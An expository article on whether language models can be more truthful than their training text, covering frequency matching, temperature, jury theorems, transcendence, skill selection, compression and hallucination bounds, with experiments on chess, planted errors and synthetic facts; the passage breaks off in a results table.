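# Can a language model be more truthful than the text it learned from?

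## What "more truthful than the corpus" means

Large language models learn by imitating text, most of it scraped from the web. This corpus includes textbooks and encyclopedias, but also rumours, outdated news, folklore and jokes. Much of it was never meant to be factual. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, give the example of a story in which dragons live behind a mountain range. People still use these models to look up facts, which raises the question of whether a model repeats the errors in its corpus, averages them out, or is right more often than its sources.

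An early paper on the problem, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), called language modelling "somewhat truthful by default". Its main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. On standardised tests of expert knowledge, GPT-3 got 44% of the answers right, well above both guessing and human crowdworkers, and it tended to be more accurate where it was more confident. But when asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, it answered 10%, which is a popular myth, since people use practically all of it. The paper argued that GPT-3 repeated such myths because it was good at its training task, so a bigger model of the same kind would keep repeating them. It labelled this argument speculative.

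### Learning to predict text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next distribution.

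Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in real text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the probability was 0.44, the loss is 0.82; if it was 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, and the loss formula has no term for truth.

Now suppose that a question turns up all over the corpus, that 70% of the pages answer A and 30% answer B, and that nothing in the surrounding text hints at which is coming. If the model gives A the probability $q$, its average loss is

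$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that moved to 0.9, out of greater confidence in the majority, would pay 0.76. The best predictor therefore gives each answer the probability with which it appears in the corpus. This is frequency matching. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the general version: with unlimited data and a free choice of function, the model that minimises the loss is exactly the average of its sources.

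The condition about hints matters because real text is full of them. The same sentence ends differently in a physiology textbook and a horoscope column, and a good predictor gives each ending the probability that fits the context. So the relevant frequency is how often an answer follows *this* context, which can be far from how often a word occurs overall. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of 105 models with general word frequencies and found that the most popular answer was also the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. This rules out the simple idea that models echo common words, but we can conclude much less about frequency matching itself, since nobody counted how often "potato" follows a request to name a vegetable.

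Temperature is a setting that a program uses when picking tokens from a trained model. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 44% at temperature 1, 59% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. At zero the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. On the 70/30 question, a frequency-matching model answers B three times in ten at temperature 1 and always answers A at zero, which is an improvement only if A is true.

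A model that has only been through this prediction stage is a base model. Further stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. On one account, set out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the base model has learned to simulate many personas (the traits and values that persist across one speaker's documents), and post-training assembles an assistant from fragments of them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support for this account. It found the internal direction that marks the assistant character in two post-trained models and pushed the matching base models along it. The base models then tended to complete phrases such as "My job is to" in the voice of helpful kinds of people.

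Post-training also makes a model's probabilities follow corpus frequencies less closely. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a test in which a coin flip decides whether the next task is harmful or harmless. The base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the two sides about equal probability, while the post-trained version puts substantially more on whichever side leads to the harmless task. An assistant's accuracy on factual questions is therefore poor evidence of what imitation alone can achieve. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That improvement comes partly from people who graded the answers.

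### Four comparisons

"More truthful than the corpus" has at least four readings, and the myth that people use only 10% of their brains is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a corpus has 100 web pages that each answer the same ten questions about the human body. On nine of the questions, 60 pages are right and the other 40 give many different wrong answers. On the tenth, how much of the brain people use, 70 pages say 10% and 30 say practically all of it. A base model learns these frequencies perfectly and answers at temperature zero.

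The average page gets 5.7 answers right (nine times 0.6, plus 0.3). The model gets nine right, because the most common answer is true for nine of the questions, so it easily beats the average page. It only matches the majority answer, which also scores nine, and it gets the brain question wrong because the majority does. If one page, perhaps by a neurologist, has all ten right, the model does worse than the best single source. Every correct answer already appears on some page, so the model gives none that the corpus lacks.

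Temperature changes the result. At temperature 1, the same model would average 5.7, as the pages do. Lowering the temperature to zero raises accuracy on nine questions from 60% to 100% and lowers it on the brain question from 30% to 0%.

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as beating the best single source, meaning that the model's average score on a test exceeds the average score of every source on that test. How hard this is depends on how broad the test is. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. On an exam covering all three, it could outscore every person whose writing it learned from without ever being more accurate about the law than the lawyers. That ability is useful, but it only requires the model to copy the right source for each subject.

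The comparison with everything stated anywhere in the corpus is odder, because a large corpus contains most truths and also contains denials of many of them. Picking out the true statements is already an achievement, but to be more truthful than the corpus in this sense, a model must state a truth that no page contains. A modest way to do this is to combine facts, as when one page names a company's founder, another gives the founder's birthplace, and no page connects the two. A more ambitious way is to make a new discovery.

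A model can also decline to answer, so of two models, the one that is right more often may also be wrong more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replies "No comment" is perfectly truthful by that rule, so the test also scores informativeness. Many other tests give no credit for "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues argue rewards guessing.

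### Myths, inventions and internal signals

Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the training distribution, as the 10% answer does. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1241 × 123, when the product is 152,643. GPT-3 made that error because it had failed to learn multiplication, not because web pages had taught it that number. A better fit to the corpus should make errors like this rarer but could make imitative falsehoods more common.

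A hallucination here means a false answer that the model makes up without support in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also prove that base models will make such errors even if the corpus contains no falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. Removing every falsehood from the corpus would therefore stop a model from repeating the brain myth, but it would still make up birthdays.

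"Hallucination" has no settled meaning, as *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes, and many authors use it for anything false that a model says. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for a narrower use. Its example is a model whose corpus ends in September 2023 and which, in late 2024, names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the corpus, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

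Outsiders cannot search the corpus of most commercial models, so they need another way to tell a learned myth from a confabulation. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) proposes testing for consistency, since a learned myth should come back however the question is worded, while a confabulation should vary. Consistency is a reasonable clue but not proof, because a model can also give the same invented answer each time.

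Before a model produces an answer, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which may carry information that never appears in the answer. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if what it believes is true. *HACK* (2025) also distinguishes answers that depart from a model's internal "beliefs" from answers that are simply wrong. Whether a model has beliefs is contentious, but we can ask the weaker question of whether its activations differ systematically between true and false statements.

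Keeping track of a text's reliability helps a model predict it, because a text that has got one fact right will probably get the next one right. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows this with a toy corpus in which some texts are accurate throughout and the rest are random. If half the texts are accurate and each question has 100 possible answers, a model that ignores reliability can give the right answer a probability of only about 0.505, even in the middle of an accurate text. A model that tracks reliability can raise that probability to nearly 1. So a model could answer "10%" in a context that calls for the myth while its activations still mark the sentence as false (researchers look for such marks when they search for "truth directions"). Its output would then be no more truthful than the corpus, even though its internal encoding was.

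### Who decides what is true

All of these comparisons need a standard of truth. In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the labels in a dataset, as Weidinger and colleagues point out, and somebody had to produce those labels.

The cleanest solution is to invent the facts. Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real network of facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and generated text from simulated experts whose mistakes they controlled. The truth is then beyond dispute, but the mistakes are also artificial. A program swaps in another entity of the same type, whereas the researchers concede that human non-experts often share their misconceptions.

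Mathematics allows formal checking. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) uses software to verify every solution and shows the model each problem twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only matches frequencies must give the correct solution exactly half of the probability, so a clear preference for it needs another explanation. Krestnikov cautions, however, that "models compress text, not reality." No program can verify a claim about history or diet as it can a mathematical solution, and mathematical truths are connected by rules that a network may pick up from the other problems.

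For everyday claims, researchers rely on reference works and their own judgement. Lin and colleagues wrote both the questions and the reference answers, to roughly the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the answers, though some of those disagreements were probably the outside researchers' mistakes. Bang and colleagues later reported that some of the reference answers are incorrect. Errors in a few percent of the answers hardly matter when the best model scores 58%, as in the original study, but they do matter when models score 95%. Wikipedia is also usually in the corpus, so a test marked against it can show that a model agreed with Wikipedia rather than the rest of the web, but not that the model was more accurate than Wikipedia.

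Having experts judge a model's answers raises the level of truthfulness a study can detect, but what the experts know still limits it. When a model contradicts the panel, the study counts the answer as an error even if the model is right. Evans and colleagues compare people judging far more capable systems to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Where experts may be mistaken, later evidence is needed to settle the question.

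### Two starting intuitions

Many people first assume that a model trained to imitate text can be no better than its data. Zhang and colleagues state this view fairly before arguing against it: the model's only objective is to match what humans produce, so one might expect it to equal them at best. The view has a good reason behind it, which is that a sentence's likelihood does not reliably indicate whether it is true. Weidinger and colleagues observe that "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" look almost alike as strings of words. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a difference in goals, since an honest inquirer aims at accuracy and a language model aims to predict how a text will continue. On this view, a stronger model is better at imitating what people write, including their myths.

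On the opposite view, many noisy witnesses together can be more accurate than any one of them. If 101 witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A language model learns from far more people than that, and Abreu and colleagues stress that its training target is a group of people, never a single person. At low temperature, its output is something like the group's majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the games of weak chess players, and some of the models played better than every player in the data.

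Someone can hold both views about the same frequency-matching model, because the first describes the whole distribution it has learned, errors included, and the second describes only its top answer. Whether that top answer is more truthful than the distribution as a whole depends on how independent the errors are. If 61 of the 101 witnesses got their story from the same mistaken newspaper, the majority is wrong, and questioning another thousand of its readers will not help.

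## Theory: when imitation cancels errors and when it preserves them

Suppose 100 documents in a corpus answer the same question, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly. A base model that matches these frequencies puts 40% of its probability on the correct answer, so at temperature 1 it is right 40% of the time, whatever the wrong answers are.

At lower temperatures, it matters a great deal what the 60 wrong documents say. If they split evenly among six wrong answers, the correct answer leads each of them by 40 to 10, and a model that picks the most probable answer is always right. The same model is always wrong if all 60 repeat one myth, which makes it less accurate than the average document.

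| Temperature | Accuracy if the 60 scatter over six answers | Accuracy if the 60 share one myth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Both corpora contain the same amount of falsehood, but they differ in the size of the largest group of documents that agree on a wrong answer. Eleven correct documents would be enough to make the right answer the most common one if no wrong answer appeared more than ten times. But 41 copies of one myth would outnumber 40 correct documents, even if the other 19 documents each gave a different wrong answer.

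Errors scattered over many different answers can still keep the correct one from being chosen if they begin with the same word, because decoding picks one token at a time. Suppose the question asks for a date, the 40 correct documents give June 4, and the other 60 give six different days in May. The first token is then "May" with a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding picks it and can no longer produce June 4.

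### Condorcet's theorem and copied text

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic of majority votes in 1785. In Condorcet's jury theorem, an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

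If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of the 101 witnesses in the earlier example is right about 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With $p = 0.4$, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

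The theorem assumes independence, but web pages copy one another, and a little copying is enough to spoil the result. Suppose each writer copies one prominent page with probability $q$, and otherwise works out the answer alone and gets it right 60% of the time. Suppose the prominent page is also right 60% of the time. When it is wrong, only writers who worked alone can be right, so the correct fraction is $0.6(1-q)$, which falls below one half once $q$ exceeds one sixth. Above that threshold, the majority in a large crowd agrees with the prominent page whether that page is right or wrong, so the majority answer among a million pages is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually remove duplicates from a corpus, which helps with verbatim copies but does much less about a myth that thousands of people have retold in their own words.

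Writers can also make the same errors without copying each other, because they rely on the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that this makes independence and competence hard to satisfy together. Suppose a forged letter incriminates an innocent defendant in some trials. Across all trials, the jurors' errors are correlated, since the letter fools many of them at once. We can restore independence by looking only at trials with a forged letter, where each juror weighs the same evidence separately. But in those trials a typical juror is probably right less than half the time, so the competence assumption fails.

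We can describe a corpus in the same two ways. We can say that writers' errors about the human body are correlated, or we can take the question about brain use by itself and say that $p$ is below one half. The second description is more useful for predicting a model's answers, because the model answers one question at a time. It also shows that a high average $p$ across many questions does not prevent errors on the questions where $p$ is low.

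### Beating the best source

Zhang and colleagues turned the voting idea into theorems about imitation. Their setting has $k$ sources, which they call experts. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$, and a reward $r(x,y)$ scores the answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. $R(f)$ is the average reward on a test. A randomly chosen expert answers each training question, so the loss-minimising model $\hat f$ is the average of the experts. In this notation, transcendence means that

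$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

At temperature 1 this is impossible. The average reward of a mixture is the average of the experts' rewards,

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Zhang and colleagues then prove that transcendence holds at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the model beats the best expert when it always picks its most probable answer. Their chess models fit this result, since they surpassed the players in their data only at low temperature.

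A model that gives the most probable answer can beat the best expert it learned from. This happens, for example, when there is a single expert who knows everything but is careless, and who with some probability ignores the question and picks an answer at random. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks at random 90% of the time. The expert is right 19% of the time (10% from knowledge and 9% from luck), while each wrong answer comes up 9% of the time. The correct answer is still the most common one, so a model trained on this expert's answers can be right every time by choosing the most probable answer.

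In the other sufficient case, the experts know different fields. Suppose each of ten experts knows one field perfectly and guesses at random among ten answers in the other nine. In any field, the correct answer gets 10% of the probability from the specialist and 9% from the other experts' guesses, while each wrong answer gets only 9%. On a test that covers all the fields equally, each expert scores 19%, but a model that learns these probabilities and always chooses the most probable answer scores 100%.

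The average of several experts can favour the right answer even when none of the experts does. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who are usually wrong, but in different ways. For instance, one might choose wrong answer B 60% of the time and the other wrong answer C 60% of the time, with both choosing the correct answer A otherwise. In the average, A has 40%, while B and C have 30% each.

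All of these examples depend on the experts making different errors. If the nine non-specialists in each field share a misconception instead of guessing, the misconception gets 90% of the probability and the correct answer gets 10%. A model at temperature zero then scores 0% on the whole test, below the 10% that each expert scores. Zhang and colleagues also see no evidence in denoising that a model could find a solution that human experts could not.

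### Selection and generalization

The impossibility result at temperature 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, but real writers choose their subjects. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption and find another way for a model to beat its best source. They call it skill selection, as distinct from the skill denoising that majority voting provides.

Their Theorem 2.1 covers two experts, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_x(f_a)$ for expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ for the share of the text about $x$ that comes from $a$. For a model that reproduces the mixture to beat both experts, it must be true that

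$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0.$$

The first factor is positive where $a$ is better informed than $b$, and the second is positive where $a$ writes more. So on average over the test, the better-informed expert has to write more.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On an exam that is half law and half cryptography, each gets 60%. If they write equally about both subjects, a model trained on their text also gets 60% at temperature 1. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the model gets 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is higher than either expert's score, still at temperature 1. The model gets only 42% if each instead writes 80% of the text in the other's field.

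The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the mixture to beat both experts. The proof adds two inequalities, one for beating each expert, and their sum can be positive even when one of them fails. For example, if the lawyer is also the better cryptographer, the mixture cannot beat the lawyer, however the writing is divided between the two experts.

Selection can lead to the right answer when voting would not, because a misconception that most people share does little harm if most of them never write about the subject. Selection doesn't help with a myth that people like to repeat. Physiologists may know how much of the brain people use, but if everyone else writes about it more than they do, people who repeat the myth get more weight. Phrasing the question like a textbook passage can shift those weights, since $x$ includes everything in the context.

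In both denoising and selection, somebody in the corpus has answered the question. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill generalization" for cases where nobody has. For example, one page might name a company's founder and another might give that person's birthplace, but no page says where the company's founder was born.

Abreu and colleagues use a simple count to explain why a model would learn to combine facts instead of memorising the combinations it sees. A learner that memorises combined statements needs one table entry for each. A learner that composes needs one entry for each single fact, plus a fixed number of entries for using the result of one lookup in a second. With 1,000 single facts and 50 entries for this procedure, composing needs at most 1,050 entries. Memorising therefore takes fewer entries if the corpus contains only 800 combined statements, but composing takes fewer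 if it contains 5,000, and the same procedure then works on pairs of facts that no expert ever connected.

This argument assumes that the learner prefers the simplest function that fits its data, which neural networks do only approximately. It also assumes that the experts make no mistakes. If one of the single facts is a shared myth, composing will carry the myth into every conclusion that uses it. The task is easier when a model writes out the intermediate step. Once it has named the founder, some expert has already answered the remaining question, so selection is enough. Abreu and colleagues note that none of their three modes covers discovering something new.

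### Compression and consistent falsehoods

Voting gives a correct answer an advantage when the false answers are divided, even if the model has no tendency to produce true answers over false ones. In the scattered version of the 100 documents, the false answers together still have 60% of the probability. Could training itself move probability from false answers to true ones?

One argument that it could comes from data compression. A model's predictions define a code in which a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the cross-entropy loss also shortens the encoded corpus. The minimum description length principle recommends the model $M$ that minimises

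$$L(M) + L(D|M),$$

the length of the model's own description plus the length of the data $D$ encoded with its help.

Krestnikov applies this to a corpus of mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. For illustration, suppose there are 1,000 problems and the rules of algebra take 200 bits to store. Once a learner has stored the rules, it can work out all 1,000 correct answers. If each incorrect answer is a random pick from 16 plausible mistakes, nothing in the problem predicts it, so specifying it takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, or 4,000 bits for all the errors. A learner with limited capacity and limited training should therefore learn the rules and predict the errors badly, and so give the correct answers more than the half of the probability they would get from frequency matching.

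Now suppose that all the incorrect solutions follow one false rule. Krestnikov's example is $a(b+c) = ab + c$, where the correct result is $ab + ac$. The false rule also takes about 200 bits to describe, needs describing only once, and predicts every incorrect answer perfectly. The learner must still record which system each solution uses, but that takes the same number of bits whichever system is true. Description length therefore gives no reason to prefer the correct rule, and a consistent false system should be at a disadvantage only if it is less frequent. If the surrounding text shows which system is in use, the learner doesn't need to record it and can follow each system in its own context.

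By the same argument, compression may sometimes favour falsehood. The rule that every fourth year is a leap year is shorter than the true rule, which excludes 1900 and 2100 but includes 2000. Compression favours whatever is regular and can be stated briefly, so it favours truth only where truth is more regular than the errors competing with it.

The argument has less support as an account of what networks do. In Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematics, consistent false rules went unpenalised in all but one design, as the argument predicts. But a graded version of the argument also requires the correct answers' share of the probability to grow when the false rule takes more bits to describe, and it did not. Krestnikov has withdrawn that version and now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured.

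### Facts that appear too rarely

The theory so far concerns questions that many documents answer, or facts that a model can derive from others. A corpus also contains many details that hardly anyone mentions. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate at which a good predictor invents details of this kind, even when it learns from an error-free corpus.

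They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from a rule, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. Imagine a corpus of $n$ documents that each state one true fact of this kind. Some new documents will state facts that the corpus lacks. A method due to Alan Turing estimates what fraction will do so by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus by $n$. If many facts have appeared only once, the sample has barely begun to repeat itself, so many facts must still be missing.

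A good predictor has to allow for the missing facts. Kalai and Vempala require the model to be calibrated, much as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In their version, the statements to which a model gives a certain probability must have that probability, on average, in real text. If 20% of future statements will be new, a calibrated model has to put roughly 20% of its probability on statements that are absent from its corpus. It cannot tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. Under their assumptions, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

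$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a million documents, a seen-once share of 20%, perfect calibration and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is about 19%. The number of facts the model saw once matters because it indicates how many other facts the model never saw. The model may remember the facts it saw once perfectly well.

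Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. If a model gave its more probable statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training would not be finished. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of this miscalibration equals the size of the loss's slope under such a rescaling, and that slope is zero at a minimum of the loss.

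Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the bound to models that receive questions and to corpora that contain replies of "I don't know". They also relate the bound to the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can act as this judge if we accept statements whose probability exceeds a threshold. For a calibrated model, they prove that the rate of errors in generated text is at least about twice the judge's error rate, minus a term that is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber valid statements. Base models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that a judge can learn, but there is no pattern a judge could use to tell a stranger's real birthday from the other 364 days.

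The bound does not apply to facts that a corpus repeats, such as the capitals of countries, or to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear in many places, on their authors' web pages and in several indexes, so the bound does not explain why models make up references. The cause must be something else, perhaps too little capacity to store them all.

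It also applies only while the model stays calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to all others never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated. Lowering the temperature also breaks calibration, sometimes with good results. Suppose that 10% of the replies to questions about obscure people's birthdays in a corpus are "I don't know". For a person the corpus never mentions, a calibrated model gives that reply a probability of 10% and each of the 365 dates about 0.25%. At temperature 1, it invents a date nine times out of ten. If it picked the most probable whole answer, it would always reply "I don't know", because the other 90% is spread across the dates, just as the errors were scattered among the 100 documents.

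However, giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in the same framework and study a model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Every statement in the corpus is true by assumption, so a model can hallucinate only by innovating. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone therefore cannot solve the problem for a model that keeps producing new statements. Kalai and Vempala's bound had left open the possibility that it could, because under its weakest assumptions the bound vanishes as the corpus grows.

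Their proof assumes, as Kalai and Vempala do, that once the corpus is fixed, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for lunches and birthdays but false for the birthplace of the company's founder, where two facts in the corpus make one unseen statement far more likely than the alternatives. The theorems therefore don't rule out a model stating new truths that follow from its corpus.

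## Experiments with planted errors: random mistakes and consistent falsehoods

Researchers who plant errors in a training set know exactly which answers are wrong, and they can change how the errors are spread without changing how many there are. An early study of this kind, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At the highest ratio, a digit gets its correct label about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times. The best network still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set.

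They then concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. A classifier outputs only its top choice, so it benefits when errors are scattered, as a language model does at temperature zero. The network also needed enough clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, about 2,000 when noisy ones outnumbered them ten to one and about 10,000 at fifty to one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that, with unlimited data, certain networks tolerate any rate of evenly spread errors below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, which is 90% for the ten digits.

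### Chess games by weak players

Zhang and colleagues studied mistakes that chess players made on their own, rather than planted ones. An engine much stronger than the players can judge every move. They trained three models on games from Lichess, a free chess website that rates its players. The first model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict game records, written as text, one character at a time. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

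To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. They had already estimated Stockfish's ratings by having it play on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, which is close to greedy decoding, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

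Most of this gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning from 37.8% to only 40.0%. In some positions, though, the gain was over five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a critical position is often a good one.

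The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In their account, a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. They looked at positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of games and found that the moves varied least in the data capped at 1500. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Such positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and stronger players might also agree more often because they have found the right move. Denoising depends on how much the players' *mistakes* vary, which the researchers did not measure separately.

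Two papers from 2026 reused the released models, though neither repeated the training. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) matched the model capped at 1500 against a stronger chess model, which won 163 of 200 games and lost 7. The stronger model was rated 1837 from games against Stockfish, and its margin of victory corresponds to 363 points, which would put the capped model at about 1470. But this rating is on an engine's scale, not Lichess's, and Badanin's program let both models choose only among legal moves, so we can't tell from the match whether the capped model plays better than its sources. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained the three models further on grandmasters' games. Models with higher original caps became stronger players, and one that had started without a cap was clearly stronger still. Denoising therefore did not make up for weaker sources, at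 least when the models were used as a starting point for further training.

### Invented facts and simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues controlled the errors directly. Their invented world has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Each simulated expert had its own copy of these facts. In the denoising experiment, a program kept each fact in each copy with a fixed probability, called the coverage, and otherwise swapped one of the fact's entities for another of the same type. The experts then wrote paragraphs from their copies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete every true fact.

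With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The number of experts matters because a small group may not contain anyone who knows the answer. With five experts who each know 20% of the facts, there is a 33% chance that all are wrong about a given fact. With 100, about 20 are right, and the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

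For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and made each expert better informed about some than others. When an entity came up, an expert who was right about a fraction $s$ of a cluster wrote down a fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha).$$

Experts write nothing about clusters they know nothing about when $\alpha = 1$, but they write down a fifth of the facts in those clusters when $\alpha = 0.8$. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy whether each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$ over the tested range of 0.8 to 1.

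This result depends on denoising as well as selection. If one expert in 100 knows a cluster perfectly and the others know nothing about it, then at $\alpha = 0.8$ the 99 others make about 20 false statements for every true one. The true answer can still be the most common because the program drew each expert's errors separately. Abreu and colleagues introduced skill selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but this experiment contains no such misconceptions.

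The hardest task was to combine two facts when no single expert knew both, as in the earlier example of a company founder's birthplace. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and experts who made no mistakes. The training text included 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts known to the same expert. When no single expert knew both facts, the model got 34% of the combinations right, compared with about 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, so it usually failed to combine facts that it could state separately.

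Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined sentences in the training data, which is consistent with the counting argument for composition. Describing the individual facts in more varied words raised accuracy from 34% to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate entity before answering raised it to over 60%.

### One correct solution and one wrong one

In Krestnikov's main experiments, the training corpus contains one correct and one wrong solution to each of 5,000 mathematics problems, so neither is in the majority. If a model trained from scratch on this corpus favours the correct solution, it must have learned something from the other problems.

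One version of the corpus contains random errors. For example, a program might change the last step of simplifying $3(2x+5)-4x$ to give $2x+11$ instead of the correct $2x+15$. In the coherent version, all wrong solutions to one type of problem follow the same false rule, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$.

To measure a preference, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that the error program could have written for a problem, which is 12 on average for random errors. If the model gives the correct solution a probability of $c$ and the $n$ wrong ones probabilities of $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the correct solution's share is

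$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}.$$

A model that only matches frequencies gives exactly 50% of this probability to the correct solution, however it divides the rest among the wrong ones, so 50% is the null value for the experiment.

Researchers more often compare the correct solution with a single wrong one. When errors are random, this makes a model seem to prefer correct solutions even if it has no such preference. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct but cannot predict which of ten errors will appear in a given problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution is ten times as probable as any wrong one on every problem. The model's pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scores higher, is therefore 100%, although the correct solution's share of the probability is only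 50%.

Krestnikov's results for four model sizes show how far the two measures can differ:

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
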